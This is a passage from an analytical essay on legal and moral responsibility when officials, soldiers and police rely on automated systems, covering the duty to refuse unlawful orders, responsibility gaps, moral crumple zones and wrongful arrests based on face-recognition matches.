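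Some accounts of these cases emphasise failures of leadership or law over the role of the machines. *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* (Mulgan, 2024) places much of the blame for the scheme's illegality on the heads of legal divisions who did not pass on their staff's doubts, and on senior officials who did not press for independent advice. The Ministry of Justice similarly attributes the Horizon convictions to "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence", in a statement quoted by BCS, the professional body for computing. The ministry doubts that changing the presumption would protect people from such failures.

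The objection is mostly right about Robodebt and about Palmen's memo. Software did not mislead Social Services about the law, and officials could have averaged incomes by hand. A computer did not keep the memo from the advisory committee either. Automation did let Robodebt raise debts without an employee examining each one. An employee might have noticed that a person had been out of work for half the year, but she would have worked under the same managers, who had already heard from lawyers that averaging was a problem.

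Horizon is a harder case. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, told the Post Office that its main expert witness had failed to disclose bugs he knew about, and it still didn't tell the people it had convicted. The ministry is right that changing the rule about computers cannot make a dishonest prosecutor honest. But the presumption that computers work properly made it easier for the Post Office to benefit from keeping quiet. Missing records weakened the defendant's case, when they would have weakened the Post Office's if it had needed to prove that Horizon was reliable. The rule before 2000 might not have saved the subpostmasters, because prosecutors could often satisfy it with a routine statement that the computer was working.

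The detention tool is the best evidence that software can have an effect of its own, because ICE's leaders gave their instructions months before the agency changed the software. Trump signed his executive orders on immigration in January 2017, and in February the head of Homeland Security told officers how to carry them out. New York's officers began disagreeing with the tool's recommendations that month, so the instructions probably had some effect. But releases across the country fell by half when the software changed in June. A written order sent on the same day might have worked just as well, but nobody has tested this. It would also have been easier to challenge, because an officer could have shown a lawyer a document telling her never to recommend release. Researchers had to piece together the tool's changes from records obtained through freedom of information requests. An agency could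 reduce this secrecy by treating a change to its software's recommendations as a written order that a named official signs and a lawyer reviews before it takes effect.

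## The duty to refuse an unlawful order

An immigration officer with a written order to detain everyone could at least show it to a lawyer. A soldier may have only minutes to decide, and she can go to prison for refusing a lawful order or for obeying an unlawful one. Courts have argued for a century about when an order excuses the person who carried it out. Their answers mostly depend on what that person knew or could see, so they are hard to apply when a machine chose the target and the soldier never saw the evidence.

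### How orders became a limited excuse

In 1906 Lassa Oppenheim's textbook on international law put all the blame for an ordered war crime on the commander. *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (Articles of War, 2024), an essay by Charles Garraway, traces how lawyers gave up that view. Garraway was in the British delegation that negotiated the modern rule. A German court took an early step after the First World War, in a case about a submarine crew that had sunk a hospital ship, the *Llandovery Castle*. Members of the crew had then fired on survivors in the lifeboats. The court held that subordinates don't have to question orders and can assume they are legal, except in the rare case where everyone, including the accused, knows that an order is against the law. The crew had stopped the boats and questioned the people in them before the shooting, so they knew they were killing survivors of the hospital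 ship.

The charter for the 1945 Nuremberg trial of leading Nazis let judges consider orders when setting a sentence, but not as a defence. In 1950 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, restated the rule as Principle IV, which makes a person who acted on orders responsible "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". Lawyers usually take this proviso to excuse someone under something close to duress, such as a soldier whose officer will shoot him if he refuses, but not someone who would only lose a promotion.

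Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, reopened the defence slightly. A person who committed a crime under orders is still responsible unless all three of these conditions hold:

1. The law obliged them to obey the superior.
2. They did not know that the order was unlawful.
3. The order was not manifestly unlawful.

An order is manifestly unlawful if its illegality would be obvious to a person of ordinary sense. Article 33 treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence is available only for war crimes. Garraway doubts that Article 33 would have changed the result in any case decided under the stricter Nuremberg rule.

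An order can mislead a subordinate or put pressure on him. Vallini (2026), in *Ordine guidance, ordine coercion*, similarly distinguishes "guidance" orders from "coercive" ones, and considers how each might excuse someone through a mistake of fact, a mistake of law or duress. The constable who believed the flag could plead a mistake, and the fearful one could plead duress, though fear of a damaged career is a weak ground for it. The obedient constable has neither excuse. Vallini also treats instinctive obedience as the basis of a separate defence, but this constable radioed his doubts to the station before making the arrest, so he was hardly acting on instinct.

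The International Criminal Court first discussed Article 33 in its judgment on Al Hassan, who had served the armed group that ruled Timbuktu. The judges thought the defence was unavailable to people who only assist a crime. In Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, Fin-Jasper Langmack, a lawyer in Germany's foreign office, objects that someone who helps from a distant command centre may be even less able to tell whether the act is lawful. An analyst who adds an address to a target list could be in this position. The judges had already found that Al Hassan's lawyers had not substantiated the defence, so later judges may feel free to disagree with their view on assistance.

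### Kafr Qasim and My Lai

The best-known description of a manifestly unlawful order comes from an Israeli military court. In October 1956, hours before Israel attacked Egypt in Sinai, the army moved the start of a curfew on Arab villages near the Jordanian border from 9 pm to 5 pm. Major Melinki asked his superior, Colonel Shadmi, what to do about civilians who came home unaware of the change. According to Bilsky's *Kufr Qassem*, Shadmi answered that he wanted no sentiment and no arrests, and added an Arabic phrase meaning "God have mercy on them". Border police at Kafr Qasim then killed 49 people, including women and children, many of them returning from the fields (Al-Monitor, 2016).

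Judge Benjamin Halevi wrote that manifest illegality must wave "like a black flag" over an order, and that illegality only legal scholars can detect doesn't override a soldier's duty to obey. But he wrote that people see the flag only "if the eye is not blind and the heart is not impenetrable or corrupt". The soldiers testified that they had trouble telling Arab citizens from infiltrators, and that the curfew made this easier because they were to shoot anyone who broke it. The curfew gave them a label to use instead of looking at the person in front of them, much as an automated alert can. Commanders in several neighbouring villages had the same orders but let late residents go home, so people in the same position could see the illegality.

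The court convicted eight men, but politicians intervened and the men received pardons. Bilsky writes that they were later promoted within the defence establishment. A soldier who followed the case could reasonably have concluded that obeying was still safer.

American law uses a similar test. In 1971 a court martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering at least 22 villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Calley claimed his captain, Ernest Medina, had told him by radio to "waste them". Medina denied this, according to War on the Rocks. The judge instructed the jury that such an order was no excuse if Calley knew it was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. On appeal, his lawyers argued that this standard was unfair to soldiers of less than ordinary intelligence. The appeal court upheld the conviction, and one of its judges wrote that even the most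 ignorant soldier in Vietnam had to know he could not kill these people.

### Why soldiers presume that orders are lawful

Under the US Manual for Courts-Martial, soldiers may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and they disobey it at their peril. This inference doesn't extend to an obviously illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Just Security describes a dual obligation to obey lawful orders and disobey manifestly illegal ones, which in practice are orders to break clear and well-known rules.

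There is a good statistical reason to presume that orders are lawful. Suppose a soldier receives 1,000 orders, five of them unlawful, and judges legality correctly 90% of the time. She will doubt four or five of the unlawful orders and about 100 of the lawful ones. If she refused whenever she had doubts, she would be wrong about 22 times for every time she was right. If she refused only when the illegality was obvious, she might refuse two of the unlawful orders and none of the lawful ones, but she would then obey the other three unlawful orders.

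The result depends on how often her superiors give unlawful orders. If 200 of the 1,000 were unlawful, she would doubt 180 of those and 80 lawful ones, so more than two-thirds of her doubts would be correct. A presumption that makes sense under law-abiding commanders can mislead under others, and a new recruit can't easily tell which kind she has.

The presumption also affects the legal risks a doubtful soldier faces. She may face a court martial if she refuses an order that turns out to be lawful, but if she obeys one that turns out to be unlawful, she has a defence as long as she didn't know it was unlawful and the illegality wasn't obvious. A soldier who cares only about avoiding prison will therefore obey in nearly every doubtful case.

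### The police duty to intervene

An American police officer who sees a colleague violating someone's rights, and has a realistic opportunity to stop it, must try. This duty applies whether or not the officer has received an order.

In May 2020 the Minneapolis officer Derek Chauvin knelt on George Floyd's neck for more than nine minutes. Thomas Lane and Alexander Kueng helped hold Floyd down, while Tou Thao kept bystanders back. Lane, who was days into the job, asked twice whether they should roll Floyd onto his side, and Chauvin refused. Kueng checked for a pulse and said he couldn't find one, but Chauvin kept kneeling and none of the other officers pulled him off.

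In February 2022 a federal jury convicted Thao, Kueng and Lane of wilfully depriving Floyd of his rights by failing to give him medical help. It also convicted Thao and Kueng of failing to intervene. Prosecutors had not brought that charge against Lane, perhaps because he had spoken up, but he was still sentenced to two and a half years in prison. A subordinate who raises a doubt and then goes along with the answer, as the constable with the radio did, may not have done enough.

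The case was unusually clear because the three officers could see everything they needed to know. A man who has stopped moving and has no pulse is in danger, whatever he did beforehand. An officer who watches a colleague make an arrest based on a facial recognition match has much less to go on, because he can't tell by looking whether the man is the right one. American civil courts have extended the duty to unjustified arrests, but only where the officer standing by had reason to know that the arrest was unjustified.

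### Whether the duty reaches a machine's output

These rules support an argument that the duty to refuse offers little protection against a machine's mistakes:

1. A subordinate has a duty to refuse only if an order is manifestly unlawful.
2. Whether an order is manifestly unlawful depends on the facts that the subordinate can see.
3. A machine's output gives a conclusion without the facts behind it.
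4. So the duty to refuse rarely applies to acts that a machine directs.

Premise 1 is roughly true of soldiers but not of English constables, who need their own reasonable grounds for an arrest even if the request to make it looks lawful. Soldiers also lose the defence if they know an order is unlawful, even if nobody else would have noticed.

The law also imposes duties beyond refusing unlawful orders. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. This duty applies even when nothing looks wrong. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but the Red Cross regards the duty to verify as binding on all states. It may not apply to the person who carries out the attack. When Switzerland ratified the protocol, it declared that this part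 of the article bound only commanders of battalions and larger units, though it later withdrew the declaration. But Article 57 also requires an attack to stop if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, and this rule is not limited to those who planned the attack.

Premise 2 is mostly right, but what a subordinate could easily find out can matter too, not just what she sees. The *Llandovery Castle* crew learned the facts by asking. Courts also don't have to accept whatever a soldier says he believed. In 2016, Elor Azaria, an Israeli soldier, shot a Palestinian attacker who was already lying wounded on the ground. According to the Law Library of Congress' *Israel*, he said he thought the man was wearing explosives, because he had heard warnings at the scene and the man had a heavy coat on a warm day. The military court rejected this claim and convicted him of manslaughter.

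The rules on honest mistakes vary. Under the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excuses the accused if it means they lacked the intent or knowledge the crime requires, and the text doesn't say that the mistake must be reasonable. American military law requires the mistake to be reasonable for many offences. Courts judge reasonableness partly by what ordinary people would do, so if most people would trust a machine's high-confidence flag, a defendant can argue that doing so was reasonable. Thoughtless reliance on machines therefore becomes easier to excuse as automation bias becomes more common, even under a rule that requires reasonableness.

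Wilful blindness covers only some failures to check. In American criminal law, a person who believes that a fact is very probably true, and deliberately avoids confirming it, counts as knowing it. This could apply to an analyst who suspects that a house belongs to the wrong family and closes the file before she reaches the photographs. It wouldn't apply to an officer who stopped checking her flags because the last two hundred were right, since she suspects nothing. It also might not apply to an analyst who knows that one name in ten on her list is wrong, because she thinks a mistake about any particular name is unlikely. A 10% chance of killing the wrong person is still an excellent reason to check, but the duty to check comes from Article 57, not from this doctrine.

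Premise 3 is true of many systems, but the problem isn't unique to machines. Artillery crews have long fired at coordinates without knowing what was there. They relied on someone else having looked at the target, and that person could be held accountable. With a machine's output, it is possible that nobody has looked. Missing facts are also partly a design choice, because software can display the image, its date and the reasons for a match. The first constable had the burglar's photograph and the man's bare hand in front of him, so he can't blame the software for hiding the evidence.

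The conclusion therefore applies mainly to the soldier at the end of the chain who has a flag, no access to the evidence and no time to ask for it. It applies much less to the people who design the process, because they can see how little checking the process allows. Some instructions about machines are also suspect on their face. If a commander orders his staff to strike every flagged house without finding out whether anyone has checked it, they can see what is wrong with the order without knowing about any particular house.

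### A prisoner and an address

Suppose a sergeant points to a captured man whose hands are tied and orders a soldier to shoot him. The soldier must refuse. She can see that the man is disarmed and in custody, and no other facts matter, because the law forbids killing prisoners however dangerous they were or might become. The order would still be unlawful if the sergeant added that software had rated the man an extreme threat.

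In the second case, she operates a drone and receives an address that software has labelled a weapons store with 92% confidence. The strike may be lawful if the label is right, but if it's wrong, she may be about to kill a family. Her screen looks the same either way, and the order is not manifestly unlawful in either case. She is also unlikely to be guilty of a war crime if she fires in the honest belief that the building holds weapons, whether or not she could rely on Article 33.

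Now suppose her video shows children in the yard. This still doesn't make the strike manifestly unlawful, since the law allows an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive compared with the military advantage. But the person who approved the strike may not have known about the children, so she should report them and wait. If she then learns that the label came from an old photograph and the building is now a clinic, it has become apparent that the target isn't what the software labeled it, and the attack has to stop.

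She could also have asked when anyone last looked at the building, who was inside, and whether a person had reviewed the label. Asking is much easier than refusing because it isn't disobedience. It would also have been more useful here, because she couldn't know whether she should refuse until someone answered.

### What soldiers say they would do

In June 2025 Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed 818 active-duty American troops. They report in *Just follow orders or obey the law?* that 9% said they would obey any order, another 9% didn't know and 2% had no comment. The university describes the remaining 80% as understanding their duty. When asked to describe an unlawful order in their own words, 26% mentioned harming civilians.

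Far fewer said they would refuse particular orders. Depending on the scenario, between a third and a half were willing to disobey an order to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. Of those who got the nuclear question first, 69% said they would obey, compared with 56% of those who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey. Reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised the share willing to disobey by eight percentage points.

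The survey suggests that short reminders could do some good, but answers that shift 13 points after a few questions about the law are an unreliable guide to behaviour in combat. Soldiers don't answer such questions before a real order, so the 69% is probably the more realistic figure. Even that may be too optimistic, because no respondent had a sergeant waiting for an answer or faced a court martial for giving the wrong one. Milgram's forecasters, who also only imagined the situation, badly underestimated obedience. The survey questions also told respondents what they would be doing. A soldier who would refuse to bomb "a civilian city" might still strike a list of addresses that someone had labelled as command posts.

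The survey could understate resistance because some troops described indirect methods, such as asking questions, creating diversions or becoming "violently ill", which they may not think of as disobeying. Carpenter and Santoso also cite research by the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who found that when some troops disobey, others find it easier to do the same. But in a column quoted by UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Carpenter calls it "a murkier question" whether troops would disobey in practice.

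### The dispute over telling troops to refuse

On 18 November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all with military or intelligence backgrounds, released a video telling service members that they could and must refuse illegal orders. President Trump called it "seditious behavior, punishable by death". In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth censured one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain. Hegseth also began proceedings that could have cut Kelly's rank and pension, and Kelly sued.

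Federal prosecutors also tried to indict the six, but a grand jury refused. The proposed charge was interfering with the loyalty, morale or discipline of the armed forces, according to an unnamed source cited in ČT24's *Soudce zablokoval snahu Pentagonu degradovat Kellyho kvůli videovzkazu vojákům*. On 12 February Judge Richard Leon, appointed by George W. Bush, blocked Kelly's punishment while the case continued. He held that the punishment probably violated Kelly's right to free speech, and that no court had applied the limits on serving soldiers' speech to retired soldiers.

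The government relied mainly on *Parker v. Levy*, a 1974 Supreme Court decision that upheld the punishment of an army doctor who had publicly urged soldiers to disobey orders during the Vietnam War. Reason's *D.C. Circuit Seems Disinclined To Let Pete Hegseth Punish a Senator* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court had stressed the military's need for obedience, and that Hegseth wanted the same reasoning to cover retired officers. His lawyers argued that the video, together with Kelly's other statements, was meant to encourage disobedience, but this was Hegseth's inference about Kelly's intentions. Law&Crime's *Astounded judges force DOJ lawyer to concede that Sen. Kelly never said* reports that one of the lawyers conceded at the appeal hearing on 7 May that Kelly had never told anyone to disobey lawful orders.

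Kelly's lawyer called the punishment "textbook retaliation". According to Cole's *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly* (2026), two of the three judges seemed to agree, and pointed out that military academies teach the same duty to refuse unlawful orders. The third, Karen Henderson, seemed more sympathetic to the government. By mid-September the injunction was still in force and the appeal undecided, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026).

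Kelly has the stronger argument about what the video said. A former military lawyer writes in Deccan Herald's *Trump has put the military in an impossible situation* that he told thousands of soldiers they were obliged to refuse orders that broke clear legal requirements. But the government's worry about discipline has some basis. The video named no illegal order, and a soldier who took it as encouragement to act on every doubt would refuse many lawful orders and bear the punishment herself. The courts have so far considered only whether Kelly may say these things, not which orders a soldier should refuse.

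The lawmakers released the video while American forces were attacking boats that the government said were smuggling drugs. One of the six, Senator Elissa Slotkin, said that serving troops had told her they were worried about their own liability. These troops might know exactly who was on a boat and still not know whether the law allowed them to kill suspected smugglers, because experts disagreed about whether the laws of war applied at all. This is the kind of illegality that Halevi said only legal scholars could recognise, so a soldier who obeyed an order to fire would probably have a defence.

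An attack on 2 September 2025 was different because, after a first strike destroyed a boat, a second killed two survivors in the wreckage. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual uses an order to fire on shipwrecked people as its example of a clearly illegal order, with the *Llandovery Castle* as the precedent. The White House said the admiral in charge had acted lawfully to make sure the boat was destroyed. His critics replied that the men were shipwrecked and that anyone watching the video could see it.

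## Who answers when the overseer deferred

A drone operator destroys a house because software labelled it a weapons store, and the family inside is killed. If she honestly believed the label, she has probably committed no crime. The family's relatives will want to know whose fault the deaths were, and some philosophers think they could be nobody's. They call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions for blame.

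Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Manufacturers traditionally answered for a machine's defects and operators for its misuse, but he argued that neither rule fits a machine that goes on learning after it leaves the factory. Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), applied similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. Their arguments combine roughly as follows:

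1. People are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and knew, or should have known, that it might happen.
2. The operator didn't choose the target and couldn't tell that the machine was wrong.
3. The designer couldn't predict what the machine would learn, and warned the buyer that it would sometimes make mistakes.
4. The commander put the machine to use but could not foresee this particular mistake.
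5. Nobody can blame the machine, because nobody can punish it in a way that matters to it.
6. So no one is to blame.

Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because fighting a war justly requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

He was writing about weapons that fire without anyone's approval, whereas an overseer can say no. The argument covers her only if premise 2 is true of a person with a veto. *Who is controlling whom?* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that gives the premise some support. People watched the start of simulated moon landings and predicted which would succeed. They correctly predicted the outcome of 68% of the landings flown by a human expert and 58% of those flown by an AI, and they didn't realise that they were worse at predicting the AI. Someone who has to sense when a machine is about to fail may therefore have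 less control than her job description implies. But a constable who can look at a man's hand doesn't need to predict the software's errors.

### What the people in charge knew

Premise 4 is the weakest. A police chief may not know which flags are wrong and still know that some are. If 5% are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that 100 flags are all correct is about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). He can be almost certain that officers following the flags will go to innocent people's doors, and he decides whether they need other evidence before making an arrest. A company that sold heaters knowing that one in a thousand would catch fire could not excuse itself by saying it didn't know which houses would burn.

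It can still be right to take a known risk. If the chief tested the software, required independent evidence and ended up with fewer wrongful arrests than before, there may be nobody to blame for those that remain. This can also happen without a machine. The constable who arrested the burglar's cousin had done everything one could reasonably ask, and a witness could have picked out the same man. A gap in responsibility is worth worrying about when someone would have been to blame for the harm if a person had done the machine's work. For example, if software replaces an informer and names the wrong man, there is no longer an informer to blame for carelessness, though the officials who made the change may be at fault if they were careless themselves.

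Premise 2 also fails for many overseers, because people can be to blame for their own ignorance. A driver who falls asleep has no control when the car leaves the road, but she had control when she set off exhausted. The officer who never opened the still image didn't know the flag was wrong, but could have found out in seconds. This reply doesn't apply to an analyst who has 20 seconds per target and no access to the file, and most of the blame in her case belongs to whoever set the pace.

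### Tracking and tracing

Many governments and campaigners have responded to these worries by demanding "meaningful human control", a phrase from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a more exact sense in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions for a system, which for them includes people as well as software:

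- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so that it acts differently when these change.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The burglary case fails the tracking condition in all four versions, because the man at the door had no tattoo and the constable arrested him anyway. Whether it meets the tracing condition depends on the version. The obedient and fearful constables both suspected that the flag was wrong and knew what an arrest would do to an innocent man, so the arrest can be traced to a person with the right understanding. The constable who believed the flag had little idea of how the software fails. If his superiors had no better idea, the arrest fails both conditions. A force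 could meet the tracing condition by training a senior official and making her answerable for the software, but its constables might still ignore evidence like the missing tattoo.

Tracking also depends on whose reasons count. When ICE deleted the release option from its detention tool, releases fell by half. The system responded quickly to what the agency's leaders wanted but became less responsive to whether a particular immigrant was dangerous. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean morally relevant reasons, but people who disagree about immigration will disagree about which reasons are morally relevant, and so about whether the tool was under control.

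Christen and colleagues propose reversing the usual order, so that a person decides first and the AI objects if it detects a mistake. They think this would make it clearer that the decision belongs to the person. It might, but participants in Holbrook's drone experiment also decided first, and they changed more than half of the identifications the robot disputed.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

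The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite problem, in which blame is easy to assign but falls on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that a human operator can take the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

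A common example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. Vasquez was at fault, but an operator who is at fault can still be a crumple zone if she takes much more than her share of the blame.

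Something similar may be happening in Reno, Nevada, where a police officer named Jager arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's face recognition system matched him to a man the casino had banned. Jager took full responsibility under oath in January 2026 and accepted that he had no corroboration, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. He deserves a good part of the blame. Killinger's driving licence identified him as someone other than the banned man, but Jager suggested that an accomplice at the licensing office might have supplied it. Others contributed too. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* describes a sworn statement by a former casino guard that up to half of the alerts on his shifts were false, though the casino's security director put the rate at about 10%.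 Court records also show that someone ordered a Reno detective not to write up her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful. When an officer accepts all the blame, people are less likely to ask about that order.

Of the four invented constables, the fearful one is closest to a crumple zone. Her station made her justify every flag she rejected, yet her sergeant can truthfully say afterwards that she was free to walk away. But she knew she was probably arresting the wrong man, so she isn't blameless. The constable who stopped checking is a crumple zone only if the force gave him too many flags to check. The constable who believed the flag had the evidence in front of him, and would be taking someone else's share of the blame only if the force punished him and left his training unchanged.

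The obedient constable and his sergeant are both to blame, and neither one's guilt has to reduce the other's. Two men who push a car off a cliff can each be fully responsible. None of the four cases leaves a responsibility gap. A gap is more plausible when a force has tested its software well and the software then changes in use in a way nobody had reason to expect.

### How the public divides the blame

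Experiments on blame give Elish's worry some support. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and colleagues, 2020) asked people about fatal accidents in which a human and a machine shared control of the car. If only one of them made a mistake, people blamed that one more. If both made mistakes, people blamed the human more than the machine. When an overseer lets a wrong flag through, usually both have made mistakes, because the software made an error and she failed to correct it.

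Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, ran two experiments on bail decisions with 200 people each and found that participants blamed an AI about as much as a human for the same decision. Participants did assign the human more responsibility of other kinds, such as a duty to see that the job was done properly. It is hard to know what people mean when they blame software, and some may mean the company that made it.

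In another study, which Christen and colleagues summarise, participants chose where to send rescue or military drones with help from either an AI or a human expert. They rated the AI higher than the human expert on a trust scale but lower for moral responsibility. The public may therefore expect an overseer to take the machine's advice and to answer for it if it is wrong.

Following the advice can also protect the overseer from liability. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended the standard treatment, the doctor was safer from liability if he accepted the advice than if he rejected it. When it had recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice gave him no similar protection. If jurors judge police the same way, an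 officer who fears a lawsuit has much the same reason to follow the software as the judges who feared blame for a release.

### Evidence found because of a bad record

American courts first dealt with police reliance on computers when defendants asked them to exclude evidence. A police officer found marijuana in Isaac Evans's car after arresting him on a quashed warrant that a computer still showed as active. In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to let prosecutors use the marijuana as evidence. Courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, and this mistake seemed to be a court clerk's. Clerks have no stake in whether a prosecution succeeds, so the majority saw no reason to think that excluding evidence would make them more careful.

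*Herring v. United States* (2009) extended this reasoning to records the police keep themselves. An investigator in Alabama asked a neighbouring county whether it had a warrant for Bennie Dean Herring. The sheriff's computer there listed one, so the investigator arrested Herring, and found methamphetamine in his pocket and a pistol in his truck. A court had recalled the warrant five months earlier, and the neighbouring county called back within about 15 minutes to say it was no longer valid.

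The Court allowed the evidence by five votes to four, because the error was isolated negligence only remotely connected to the arrest. It would exclude evidence after deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, and in some circumstances after "recurring or systemic negligence". Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that the risk of losing evidence gives police a reason to keep better records, much as the risk of a lawsuit makes other people careful.

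A face match is a weaker basis for an arrest than either record, because even software that works perfectly can return a lookalike. In January 2025 a Cleveland judge, Richard McMonagle, threw out evidence against Qeyeon Tolbert, a murder suspect whom police had identified through Clearview. The judge compared the match to an anonymous informant's tip, which can't justify a warrant by itself, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. Prosecutors appealed, as ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* explains. In April 2026 NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, filed its brief *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026) with the appeal court.

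Excluding evidence does not help someone like Angela Lipps, because there was no evidence of a crime to find. An innocent person who wants a court to hold somebody responsible usually has to sue.

### Qualified immunity and the Osorio ruling

A federal law from 1871 lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. Judges later added a defence called qualified immunity, under which an official pays no damages unless the right was "clearly established" at the time. This usually requires an earlier decision on similar facts, so the first people whom police harm with a new technology are at a disadvantage. Since 2009 judges have also been allowed to grant immunity without deciding whether the official violated the Constitution, which can leave the next victim without a precedent too.

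Supporters of qualified immunity say that officers deserve fair warning of what the law forbids, and that fear of lawsuits would make them hesitate. The first point is reasonable, but the second is less persuasive for an officer with an unverified match, because she ought to hesitate. In *Green v. Thomas* (2024), a case that did not involve AI, a federal judge called the doctrine "an unconstitutional error", but lower courts still have to apply it.

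In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky applied it to face recognition. In August 2024 a man had tried to cash an apparently fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran the man's face through an AI system, which linked it to a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and to a Facebook profile in another name. Osorio lived in Nebraska. Police arrested him in Florida in January 2025, and he spent 15 days in custody before getting bail. Prosecutors dropped the case in May after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man was at the bank. The fullest account of the ruling is *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, in the Argentine legal newspaper Diario Judicial.

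Kilmer had a warrant, which normally defeats a claim of false arrest. But a warrant doesn't protect an officer who knowingly or recklessly made false or misleading statements to get it, if there would have been no probable cause without those statements. Kilmer had told the court that he found the mugshot "using investigative tools" and that it matched the video, but he didn't mention AI. Judge S. Chad Meredith reasoned that Kilmer had been on notice because his department's policy stated that a face match cannot establish probable cause without further investigation.

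Kilmer argued that no earlier case had forbidden officers to rely on face recognition alone. Meredith answered that existing decisions already barred arrests based on unreliable evidence or recklessly false statements, and that the violation would be obvious even without those decisions. He imagined a detective who walked down a street asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, whether each passer-by had robbed a bank, and then told a court that he had used "investigative tools". Any reasonable officer, Meredith argued, would know that he had more work to do. Meredith accepted that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but objected to trusting either without question. His comparison understates the software's value as evidence a little, because a match does make it more likely that someone is the culprit.

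Meredith ruled early in the case, when he had to assume Osorio's allegations were true, and refused to decide it for Kilmer on the written pleadings. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) notes that Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Evidence that Kilmer investigated further could still win him immunity. One trial judge's decision also doesn't bind other courts.

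Much of Meredith's reasoning depends on what Kilmer left out. Kilmer would have had a better defence if he had disclosed the match and a judge had still signed the warrant, because courts treat a judge's approval as evidence, though not proof, that the officer acted reasonably. The ruling therefore gives detectives a good reason to tell judges about the software, but less reason to investigate further if the judge is likely to sign anyway.

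Lipps may find it harder to use this reasoning against Detective Heck. Fargo had no written policy on face recognition, so she can't point to one that he ignored. Kilmer also relied on a precedent in which officers were not liable for failing to check information from the FBI, and Meredith distinguished it partly because checking the FBI's work is different from checking an AI's. Heck got his match from the West Fargo police, so he can say he was trusting other officers, although their information came from the same kind of software. In its answer to the suit, Fargo stresses that other agencies ran the searches and pleads that any fault belongs to Lipps herself or to parties outside the city's control, according to Biometric Update.

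An older kind of mistake, jailing someone on another person's warrant, may offer her a better comparison. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused immunity to deputies who had done this to Jennifer Heath Box. According to the Institute for Justice (2025), whose lawyers represent Box, the judge wrote that officers violate the Constitution if they have plenty of time to check but ignore visible differences between the person and the description. The same reasoning would count against an American officer who arrested a man without the burglar's tattoo.

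### Cities and software companies

An officer who is sued takes the blame in court but rarely pays. Joanna Schwartz found in *Police Indemnification* (2014) that governments paid 99.98% of the money plaintiffs won in civil rights suits against the police.

Suing the city directly is harder than suing its officer. Under a 1978 Supreme Court decision, a city is liable for an employee's constitutional violation only if its own policy or custom caused it. Poor training can count, but the plaintiff usually has to show that the city ignored a pattern of similar violations, which the first few people arrested on false matches can't do. However, a city can't claim qualified immunity. Killinger's lawyers are taking this approach against Reno and have asked the judge to hold the city liable without a jury trial. English law is simpler because a chief constable is liable for a constable's unlawful arrests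 and the police have to justify the arrest. An innocent man can therefore get compensation without a court deciding which officer was most to blame.

Plaintiffs in these cases have mostly not sued the software companies. Osorio sued the detective, Lipps sued the detective and the city, and Robert Dillon sued a police department and two sheriff's offices, according to ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026). Clearview states that its results are not admissible in court, which is sensible advice and also helps the company argue that any arrest was the police's decision. The Reno casino ran its own system and has settled with Killinger.

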